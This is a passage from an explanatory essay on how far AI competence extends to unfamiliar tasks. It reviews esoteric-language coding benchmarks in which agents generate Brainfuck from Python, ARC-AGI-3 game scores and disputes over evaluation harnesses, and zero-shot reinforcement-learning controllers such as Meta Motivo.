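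Sharma and Chopra relate this division to scarcity. On their account, a model must see a certain amount of a language before it can write valid code, and after that the main obstacle is translating the algorithm. Their repository counts fit this poorly, since Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace but had the highest scores. Whitespace's score of zero may also partly reflect strict marking. A Whitespace interpreter is supposed to ignore visible characters, but the one used in the study rejected any program that contained one. But a more lenient interpreter might not have helped much, because it would have treated the spaces between stray English words as instructions.

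### Whether the languages are simply harder

A program is harder to write in Brainfuck than in Python, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference in scores. Sharma and Chopra respond in an appendix that difficulty alone doesn't usually reduce scores to single digits, since AI systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and improved on long-standing mathematical results. They also note that models do well in moderately uncommon languages such as Rust.

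These comparisons don't settle the matter. An olympiad medal shows that a system can find hard proofs, not that it can track a pointer through thousands of symbols, and Rust is both better known than Brainfuck and much easier to write. Sharma and Chopra also concede part of the objection. In the main text, they attribute the benchmark's difficulty more to its deliberately exotic syntax than to the lack of training data. In the appendix, they acknowledge that a causal test would need an invented language, with researchers varying how much of it a model saw in training while keeping the complexity of its syntax the same.

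New languages with conventional designs come close to such a test. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, which share many features with mainstream languages but had very little public code when the models were trained. On the hardest of three problem sets, four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved between 59% and 89% of the problems in Python and Java but at most 1% in the new languages. Further pretraining on the little code available raised this to about 15%, and adding a step that restored the model's ability to follow instructions raised it above 25%.

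So a lack of training data can cause almost complete failure even when a language is not especially hard. But the models in the initial test had no documentation, and a good programmer who had never seen Gleam would also fail without a manual. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure in Form, a language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for a set of tasks that relied on Form's own idioms. On another set, closer to general symbolic programming, the best model completed 46.9%. This fits the idea that performance depends on how often a task's reusable parts appear in the training data, not how often the whole task does.

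*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) let models search the documentation and run code for Cangjie, a conventional language that the Chinese company Huawei released in 2024. With both tools, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max went from solving 8% of the problems to 74%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 45% to 82%. With documentation search alone, Qwen3-Max solved 54%.

A manual and an interpreter can therefore close most of the gap in a conventional language. The models in EsoLang-Bench also had a manual and, in three of the five conditions, feedback from an interpreter, but they never scored above 11.2%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and allowed different numbers of attempts, but it suggests that much of the remaining gap came from how awkward the esoteric languages are, not just their rarity.

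### Agents that could build their own tools

Three months after introducing the benchmark, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) used it for a different kind of test. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* evaluates six coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them edit files and run commands. The test left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run code any number of times but could submit only three answers to each problem.

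The agents solved these percentages of the problems:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
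| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 solved at most nine problems in any language in the first study, but 319 out of 320 in the second. The feedback in the first study showed the model every test input and correct output, while the second study revealed neither, so easier tests don't explain the improvement. Better documentation may account for some of it. The first paper presents a Shakespeare program containing the line "You are 72" as a verified solution, while the guide in the second study warns that such a line is invalid.

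The agents' logs point to a larger cause. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the target code instead of writing it directly. Their instructions did not suggest this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

On the fourth Brainfuck problem, adding two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then switched to generating Brainfuck with a Python library it wrote, and the resulting 24,500-character program passed every test. The library let Opus refer to cells by name and tracked the pointer's position. If the pointer was on cell 3 and the next step needed cell 10, the library printed seven `>` symbols. Opus also wrote routines for copying a cell, comparing numbers and adding decimal digits, which it could reuse in later problems. When a program failed, Opus could correct the Python and generate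 the Brainfuck again, which is much easier than finding one wrong symbol among 24,500.

Whitespace changed the most. It had been the only one of the four languages in which no model had solved any problems, and it became the easiest. Its programs are written in invisible characters, but its instructions are fairly ordinary, such as adding, reading and printing numbers. Before attempting the first problem, Opus wrote an 84-line translator that turned readable names for these instructions into spaces, tabs and line breaks. Models had failed earlier largely because they had trouble writing the notation, rather than because they couldn't program in the language.

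### What happened without the generators

To find out whether metaprogramming caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues prohibited it. Opus 4.6 then solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Python itself was not essential. When the agents had to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust generators, they solved 55 and 79.

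The researchers enforced the prohibition by removing the agents' access to the command line, which has uses besides running generators, so the loss of other tools may have caused part of the drop in scores. Even the reduced scores were well above those in the first study, in which no model had solved more than five Brainfuck problems. Opus and GPT-5.4 could therefore write a fair amount of Brainfuck directly under the new conditions, and metaprogramming more than doubled their scores.

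Sharma and colleagues then tested whether the weaker agents lacked the strategy or the ability to carry it out. They gave three of these agents written advice, based mainly on Opus's work, to use Python as a compiler (a program that translates one programming language into another), store numbers as decimal digits, and fix the generator instead of the generated code. With this advice, Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 problems in Brainfuck, while GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 8 and Haiku 4.5 fell from 4 to 3.

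A library of working code made a much bigger difference. It contained general routines for managing cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems. With both the library and the advice, Sonnet rose from 12 to 64, the same score as Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53. Haiku reached only 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently combine routines they were given but had trouble writing reliable ones themselves, while Haiku seems to have struggled even to combine them.

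The weakest agents did poorly even with unlimited attempts. Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run code on each problem, from three to no limit. Opus improved as the limit rose, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. Opus also solved more of the first 20 Brainfuck problems than Sonnet did while using fewer tokens, because each further problem took fewer tokens once it had a library.

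Scores on familiar work did not predict these results. All six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real faults in popular Python projects. Kimi K2.5 was within two points of GPT-5.4 on that test, but averaged 11.3% in the esoteric languages against GPT-5.4's 99.7%. The agents' scores were much further apart in the unfamiliar languages, at least when they had to find their own way of working, whereas they should have stayed fairly close if competence simply carried over.

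### When a familiar skill can reach an unfamiliar task

The successful agents solved each problem in a familiar language and built a reliable way to translate the solution into Brainfuck, without becoming as fluent in Brainfuck as they were in Python. People also use this strategy. *Writing a ray tracer in Brainfuck* (mTvare6, September 2026) describes a Brainfuck program that produces realistic three-dimensional images. Its programmer designed a small, more convenient language and wrote a Python program to translate it into Brainfuck. Programmers have written compilers for decades, so the strategy is itself well represented in the training data.

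This makes the skew in a model's competence less restrictive than the first study suggested. The data may contain very little Brainfuck, but it contains a lot about Python, binary numbers and compilers, and an agent that can combine these needs little practice in Brainfuck itself. A model's direct performance in a rare language, or on the ciphers, can therefore greatly understate what it can achieve with tools.

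This route is not always available. Brainfuck's rules are short and exact, so an agent can write a translator and know what each symbol will do. If the rules are hidden, as in games without instructions, the agent first has to discover them, and the choice of harness also affects scores in those games. Brainfuck programs are also quick and easy to test. An agent designing a drainage system for an unfamiliar kind of soil could write a simulation in Python, but it might not discover a mistake in the simulation until the field flooded.

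The unfamiliar task must also share its structure with something familiar. All the esoteric languages in these studies can in principle carry out any computation that Python can, so a translation always exists. Other tasks may have no such translation. A composer could describe a new musical scale exactly, and an agent could write software to play it, but the agent could not learn from the software which melodies in that scale a trained listener would find moving. Even where a translation exists, the agent has to be able to construct it, and Haiku could not do this reliably even when it already had most of the components.

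The esoteric languages changed only the medium. The problems were ones that an introductory programming course might set, such as counting vowels, sorting numbers and finding a greatest common divisor. The models could already solve such problems and recognize a correct answer, and the Python half of the agents' method depended on that ability. A similar approach might work for a strange objective if a program can compute how well a plan meets it. The loaf-mover, for example, could write a function that counts the loaves passing the clock and then search for the plan with the highest count. Neither study tested a strange objective, and many objectives are much harder to put into code than a count of loaves.

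## Games that do not tell the player the goal

The agents that wrote Brainfuck had a manual for the language and a full statement of every problem. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides neither, so an agent has to play to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning.

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs yearly contests in machine reasoning. It introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), arguing that the competence of current models is skewed. The foundation claims that a reasoning model can automate a field only if its base model already knows the field well and something can check its answers exactly, and that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. If so, models should fail at games unlike anything in their training data while people manage them,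 and this is what happened for the first few months.

### What a player has to discover

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the actions can include five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

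In the game BP35, pressing the left key moves the player one cell to the left unless a solid block is in the way. Clicking on a green support removes it. When gravity points upward, the player rises whenever the cell above is clear. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 354 such mechanisms in the 25 public games. A new player knows none of them in advance and has to learn them by pressing keys, clicking on things and watching what happens.

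The designers kept out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that one shape can enclose another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. They also tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the rest of the set. They regarded two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

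Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the foundation considered including it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The final collection has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on half of these 110, called the "semi-private" set.

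### How the score works

The score for a level compares the number of actions the agent took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)²

The foundation sets the baseline for a level at roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking and using tools don't lower the score. An agent earns a small bonus for beating the baseline, which can offset slower levels, but no game can score above 100%.

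Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. The score therefore depends both on whether an agent finds and reaches the goal and on how many actions it takes, and a middling score could reflect a weakness in either.

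### Scores from March to December

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2%. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of every five-level game and got no further would have scored 6.7%, so these models must have either failed most of the first levels or taken far more actions than people did. GPT-5.4 scored this low even though it had mastered the esoteric languages when given tools.

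Pretraining on human text doesn't seem to have helped much at first. The winning entry in a 2025 preview contest had no knowledge of human writing, yet it scored 12.6% on hidden games. It used a four-layer image network that learned by trial and error which actions would change the screen, and it searched widely until it found a winning combination. Its score isn't strictly comparable with those of pretrained models, because the games were different.

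In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The first large gains came in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5, released two weeks later, scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's table of results.

Sol's low score puzzled its developers, because the model had already finished Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

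OpenAI changed both settings. Its own harness kept the reasoning and, when the record grew too long, summarised it instead of cutting it (compaction). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. So a large part of Sol's gap with the average human tester came from losing its earlier reasoning and parts of the record, though a gap of about 10 points remained.

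GPT-6 Astra closed the gap in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000.

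| Model, 2026 | Games | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The harness can't account for the whole rise, since the score without preserved reasoning went from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it failed at a third of the games.

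Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize attributes its performance partly to how it turned each game into a compact symbolic model. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Like the coding agents that generated Brainfuck from Python, Astra translated something unfamiliar into a form in which it was already competent, but it first had to discover how each game worked.

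GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November. ARC Prize announced the results of its yearly contest on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this model, too, did much worse with the Standard harness, scoring 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

Contestants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which used an open-weight Qwen model and scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents tested hypotheses in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The model had no training on the test games. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design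 and training choices, none of which was enough alone.

Smaller commercial models have made much less progress. Claude Haiku 5.5 solves 89% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark of grid puzzles whose rules the solver must infer from examples, but ARC Prize lists it at 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's October scores are 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. As with the esoteric languages, models with similar scores on an established test can perform very differently on unfamiliar tasks.

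### Which harness gives the fair number

When the foundation launched the games, it refused to use specialised harnesses for official scores because a harness can contain human insight into the games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such gains don't carry over to new games. The TR87 result also showed that the model could read the screen and issue commands, so the test's format did not cause its low scores.

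OpenAI's complaint concerned two general settings, retained reasoning and compaction, which it uses both when training its models and when running them in ChatGPT. Neither gives the model any advice about games. On this view, the official harness had been testing the model under conditions in which nobody uses it. Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. Different companies would then run under different settings, which he considered acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

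Astra's two scores reopened the argument in September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the benchmark as saturated at 99.9%. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison because the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

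Some harnesses provide much more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's mechanics as a program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% this way, though the procedure reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for Claude Opus 5 inside its own agent system, against 30% for the model alone. Here the developers supplied a method for investigating an unknown world, which is a large part of what the benchmark was supposed to test. Astra seems to have developed a similar method without being given one.

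General and specialised help are hard to tell apart. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction in an agent that used the same code for games, mazes and command-line work. The new instruction encouraged the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and a script then restated the goal and prompted it to continue. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. A version organised specifically for these games still did better, although it contained no additional rules or solutions. Letting a script decide when to restart a lost game closed 34% to 60% of the gap. The agent already had the convention for restarting but had not used it reliably. These gains used more tokens, so some of them may come from the extra computation.

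The Standard harness treats all models alike, which is an advantage when ranking different companies' models. The adapter, which restores the model's plan after each move without adding knowledge of any game, is the better guide to whether a model's competence extends to unfamiliar goals. A player who forgot the plan after every move would also do badly at a familiar game like chess, so a drop in score caused by forgetting is little evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity. A direct check would be to run a well-known puzzle game in both harnesses and see whether forgetting lowers the score as much there.

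### New goals that people can guess

By that measure, the best models no longer show a gap on these games, which is a serious problem for the foundation's original argument. Astra had no manual, no stated goal and no existing game to copy, yet it learned faster than most people. It could not have done so if competence were confined to the particular tasks in the training data.

One possible explanation is that similar games had entered the training data. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. While solving ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. This is the benchmark's colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. A developer could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, which would make the genre familiar to the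 model even though each private game remained new. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones to reduce this risk, but this doesn't protect against a developer who invents a varied enough collection.

Even without such practice, the games are a limited test of strange objectives. Their designers built them from ideas about objects, space and purpose that people acquire in early childhood and that human writing constantly takes for granted. They then sent back any game that too few people could finish. A game with a goal that nobody would think of would have been sent back, however simple its rules. The goals are therefore new in their exact form, but not alien to people.

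The think-aloud study by Liu and colleagues shows in more detail where the players' guesses come from. They recorded 64 people describing their thoughts as they played the public games, and kept the 144 playthroughs in which the player won. They compared these with 119 successful runs by models in three harnesses, including the one that writes game mechanics as programs, and treated the models' written reasoning as the equivalent of speech.

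Both people and models drew analogies with things outside the game, people in 25.7% of playthroughs and models in 21.8%. One person thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea after trying it. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another model recognised a version of Lights Out, an electronic puzzle in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

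Players sometimes understood a mechanism before they had seen it work. People did this in 4.0% of cases and the models in 7.3% to 11.3%, depending on the model and harness. The models' expectations about how a game should behave were therefore at least as useful as people's. The models learned those expectations largely from human data, so we would expect this result if pretraining had given them a human sense of what games are like.

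Liu and colleagues found 83 occasions on which a model had not yet determined what would complete a level. On 79 of them, the model already had at least one candidate goal, compared with 36 of 57 such occasions for people. In the game AR25, one model recorded that the goal was unknown but might be to align a shape with a target or fit it into a template. The models were choosing from a stock of plausible goals and using feedback to eliminate the wrong ones. This method works well when the stock includes the true goal, and the way the games were selected made that likely.

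These percentages aren't precise comparisons, because a model in a harness writes out more of its assumptions than a person does, and because GPT-5.6 Sol labeled most of the material, with people checking samples. The models' records also contain 593 wrong conclusions about mechanisms. Familiar expectations evidently misled the models quite often, but they later corrected 451 of these conclusions.

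### Games that defy familiar expectations

Liu and colleagues conclude that future benchmarks should include counterfactual mechanisms, which are rules that contradict what experience suggests. Their example is Mars, an open-world game from 2024 that alters the terrain, the behaviour of characters and the order in which tasks depend on one another. Players who rely on common sense will make wrong predictions, so they have to learn the actual rules by experiment. Liu and colleagues also suggest games in which effects emerge from combinations of simple parts, so that nobody, including the designer, has written down the mechanism the player needs to find.

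In Alam's reversed board games, familiar associations with winning interfered with an unusual rule. Similar interference could do more damage in an interactive game that doesn't state its goal, because a player who misreads the rules also chooses uninformative experiments. But the player would also get feedback, which Alam's models did not. A model that corrects three-quarters of its mistaken conclusions might need more actions but still be able to master the game.

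If the mechanisms changed, a person could still guess the goal. But suppose a level ended only when the player had moved left as many times as there were blue cells on the screen. The calculation is trivial, but nothing on the screen would suggest it, and both people and models would probably wander until they ran out of moves. Their failure would show that the goal was hard to discover, but not that it was hard to pursue.

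ARC-AGI-3 requires an agent both to work out the goal and to reach it, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns an agent that already has its goal. A game that states the goal would therefore test the thesis better. One version might ask the player to fit a block into a matching outline, and the other might ask the player to make the number of left moves equal the number of blue cells. Both versions would have the same controls, and their shortest solutions would take about the same number of moves. An agent that writes a game's rules as logic could add either goal as one more line. If such an agent did worse on the second version, neither poor memory nor failure to guess the goal could explain the difference.

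## Humanoid and robot controllers trained on human demonstrations

Some controllers for simulated bodies allow a test close to the one ARC-AGI-3 leaves out, in which the agent is told its goal at the start and the goal can be anything. These controllers take a reward function as input, which is a formula that scores each position of the body. A user can enter a formula that rewards walking forwards, or keeping the left wrist level with the right knee, and the controller starts to act on it within seconds.

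Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, and a new reward normally requires new training. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) define a zero-shot agent as one that learns about an environment without any rewards and can then pursue any reward function it is given, with no further learning or planning. They point out that, if practicality were no concern, developers could easily build one by listing all possible reward functions, to some level of precision, and training a policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each. A system containing the whole list would satisfy the switching reading of the orthogonality thesis. Real controllers have to compress the list, which favours some rewards over others.

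### How one controller can accept any reward

A leading method, forward-backward representations, keeps the consequences of an action separate from their value. Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and then follows a certain policy. Let M(s, a, s′) be the average number of later visits to state s′, with distant visits counting for less than early ones. If r(s′) is the reward in s′, the long-run value of the action is

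Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

M does not depend on the reward, so the agent can learn it in advance. A full table of M for every policy would be impossibly large, so two neural networks approximate it. The forward network, F, converts the state, the action and a label z for the policy into a list of d numbers. The backward network, B, converts a possible future state into another list of d numbers, its features. Training adjusts the networks until

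M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that falls in s′, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Putting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z

where z is the average of B(s)r(s) over the states in the data. The same d numbers therefore summarize the reward and label the policy that pursues it. To take up a new reward, the agent calculates z once and then always chooses the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest.

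According to a theorem from Touati and colleagues, this policy would be optimal for every reward function if the approximation were exact. One set of networks could then pursue any goal, and strange goals would be no harder than familiar ones. But for the approximation to be exact, the data would have to cover every state, and d would have to be infinite in a continuous environment. With a finite d, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the d features.

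In a simple example, a house has a kitchen and a pantry downstairs and two bedrooms upstairs, and the agent's data divide equally among the four rooms. The two features have the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), so the first is the same everywhere and the second distinguishes downstairs from upstairs. The reward is 1 downstairs and 0 upstairs, or (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying either feature by the reward, room by room, gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which averages to 0.5, so z is (0.5, 0.5). Half the first feature plus half the second is (1, 1, 0, 0), so z captures the reward exactly.

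Now suppose the reward is (1, −1, 0, 0), meaning that the agent should be in the kitchen and stay out of the pantry. Both averages are (1 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4, so z is (0, 0). Every action then has an estimated value of zero, and the agent acts as if it had no reward. A mixed reward of (3, 1, 0, 0) gives z = (1, 1), as does (2, 2, 0, 0), so the agent would go downstairs but would not prefer the kitchen to the pantry. Many people do have that preference, so the agent can fail to register a reward even when it is an ordinary one.

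Two more features, each for the difference between the rooms on one floor, would cover every possible reward in this house. Larger environments need many more. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact version needs at least as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, the estimated values for some rewards can have arbitrarily large errors. The humanoid controller Meta Motivo uses 256 dimensions for a body whose state consists of 358 numbers. Even if each of those numbers could take only two values, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁷ states.

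Training also causes errors, because the networks and the policy depend on each other while both are still changing. Zheng and colleagues avoided this circular dependence by learning about one fixed policy and then improving on it once, which raised zero-shot performance by 24% on average.

Some objectives can't be expressed as fixed scores. For example, no fixed score for each room would require an agent to divide its time evenly among the four rooms. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method can miss the best policy for such objectives, and proposes a variant that can in theory optimize them all.

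The approximation can work well in practice. Touati and colleagues tested forward-backward controllers on 13 tasks with fairly simple simulated bodies. With good exploration data and no human demonstrations, these controllers reached 85% of the performance of controllers trained on the reward itself.

### Which features serve random rewards best

An agent with few features can't optimize for every reward, and the rewards it gives up don't necessarily depend on human interests. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived the best features for a closely related method when the rewards are random. In one kind of task, the agent had to reach a random state. In another, every state had a random reward, and in a third, only a few states had rewards, each of random size and sign.

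The same features turned out to be best for all three. In the simplest case, where actions have predictable results and distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, they are the leading eigenfunctions of

Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, where Δ⁻¹ = Σ γᵗPᵗ

Here P describes one step of movement under a reference policy, γ is the discount for each step of delay, and the star denotes the same process with time reversed. The sum combines where the agent is likely to go with where it is likely to have come from. Its leading eigenfunctions are the patterns of reward across states that it magnifies most.

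These are broad patterns. With a discount of 0.9, a reward that stays at 1 for a long stretch of the agent's path adds up to nearly 10, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 at every step adds up to about 0.5. An agent with limited capacity should therefore preserve the difference between upstairs and downstairs before the difference between neighbouring floor tiles. This skew exists even if nobody's preferences enter the training. Human data could still affect it through the reference policy, which in practice is usually whatever produced the training data. Ollivier's result assumes that the agent's policies stay close to that reference, and Ollivier is unsure how far it holds beyond this.

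The choice of practice tasks introduces another skew. Most methods draw z at random during training, with every direction equally likely. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this wastes much of the training, because a random combination of features mostly rewards differences that the body can't produce. They prove that the variance in score between policies on a random task averages

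(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where each λ measures how much achievable behaviour varies along one direction. If behaviour varied by one unit in 10 of 256 directions and not at all in the rest, the average would be about 0.04, compared with 1 for a task aligned with one of the ten. The agent can hardly tell a good policy from a bad one on such a weak signal.

Bendib and colleagues instead took their practice tasks from recorded behaviour. For each stretch of movement, they chose the reward under which it would score highest. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average. They note that standard benchmark tasks, such as gaits, jumps and flips, are "not arbitrary", because they encourage behaviour that is plausible for the body. The gain was therefore on tasks that resemble the new practice tasks.

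Part of this bias is harmless, because an agent loses little by neglecting a reward under which no policy can do much better than any other. But if the recordings show people, the practice also leaves out things that the body could do but people don't. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) make the general point that there are so many possible rewards that an agent's success on new ones depends critically on which rewards are assumed plausible in training.

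### Meta Motivo and 29 hours of human movement

Meta Motivo, which researchers at Meta released in December 2024, controls a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained it by the forward-backward method, using about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings as a guide (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). The 8,902 recordings include walking, dancing and household activities, but none that the researchers recognized as involving objects.

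During training, a separate network learned to distinguish the recorded movements from the controller's own, and the controller paid a penalty when the two were easy to tell apart. In simplified form, it maximized

F(s, a, z) · z − α × (distance from the recordings)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The recordings also supplied most of the practice. About 60% of the values of z came from recorded movements, 20% from states that the controller had reached itself, and only 20% from random directions. When the researchers used random directions alone, performance fell substantially on every kind of test. When they used recorded movements alone, the controller did worse on reward functions.

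Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo on 45 reward functions and, for comparison, trained a separate controller for each one with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each TD3 controller trained for 30 million steps, the equivalent of more than eleven days of movement, whereas computing z for Meta Motivo took about ten seconds. Meta Motivo averaged 61% of TD3's score, and a larger version with 288 million parameters averaged 72%. The comparison slightly favours TD3 because, for each reward, it uses the best of five TD3 runs but the average of five for Meta Motivo.

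Meta Motivo scored lower than TD3 partly because it moved more like a person. Fifty judges watched pairs of clips from the two systems and found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases on the reward tasks, and TD3 in only 4%. They also judged the two about equally successful at what the task described, despite the gap in scores. The lower score would matter little to someone who wanted a natural-looking jump, but the human data had made the controller worse at maximizing the score.

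The recordings also influenced behavior that the reward didn't specify. One reward formula defined running only as moving above a certain speed, in any direction. Meta Motivo ran straight ahead, and the researchers think this is probably because most of the recorded runs go forwards. TD3 satisfied the same kind of formula in completely unnatural ways.

Many of the 45 rewards include a small penalty for effort. The penalty depends on the commands the controller sends to the joints, but B receives only the state of the body, so no value of z can express the penalty. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that they instead relied entirely on the human-guided training to discourage rapid, unnatural movement.

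### Rewards near to and far from the recordings

Tirinzoni and colleagues say that Meta Motivo struggles with problems far from the recordings, such as movement on the ground. Their scores for individual rewards make it possible to check this. They also tested a planner that used an exact copy of the simulator to search for good sequences of actions. The planner took at least half an hour to produce ten seconds of movement, but it didn't imitate the recordings, so its scores roughly indicate how hard each type of task is in itself. The table shows Meta Motivo's and the planner's scores as percentages of TD3's.

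| Type of reward | Number of rewards | Meta Motivo | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89 | 82 |
| Walking or running upright | 8 | 87 | 102 |
| Poses on or near the ground | 6 | 71 | 88 |
| Moving in a crouch | 4 | 67 | 100 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 57 | 36 |
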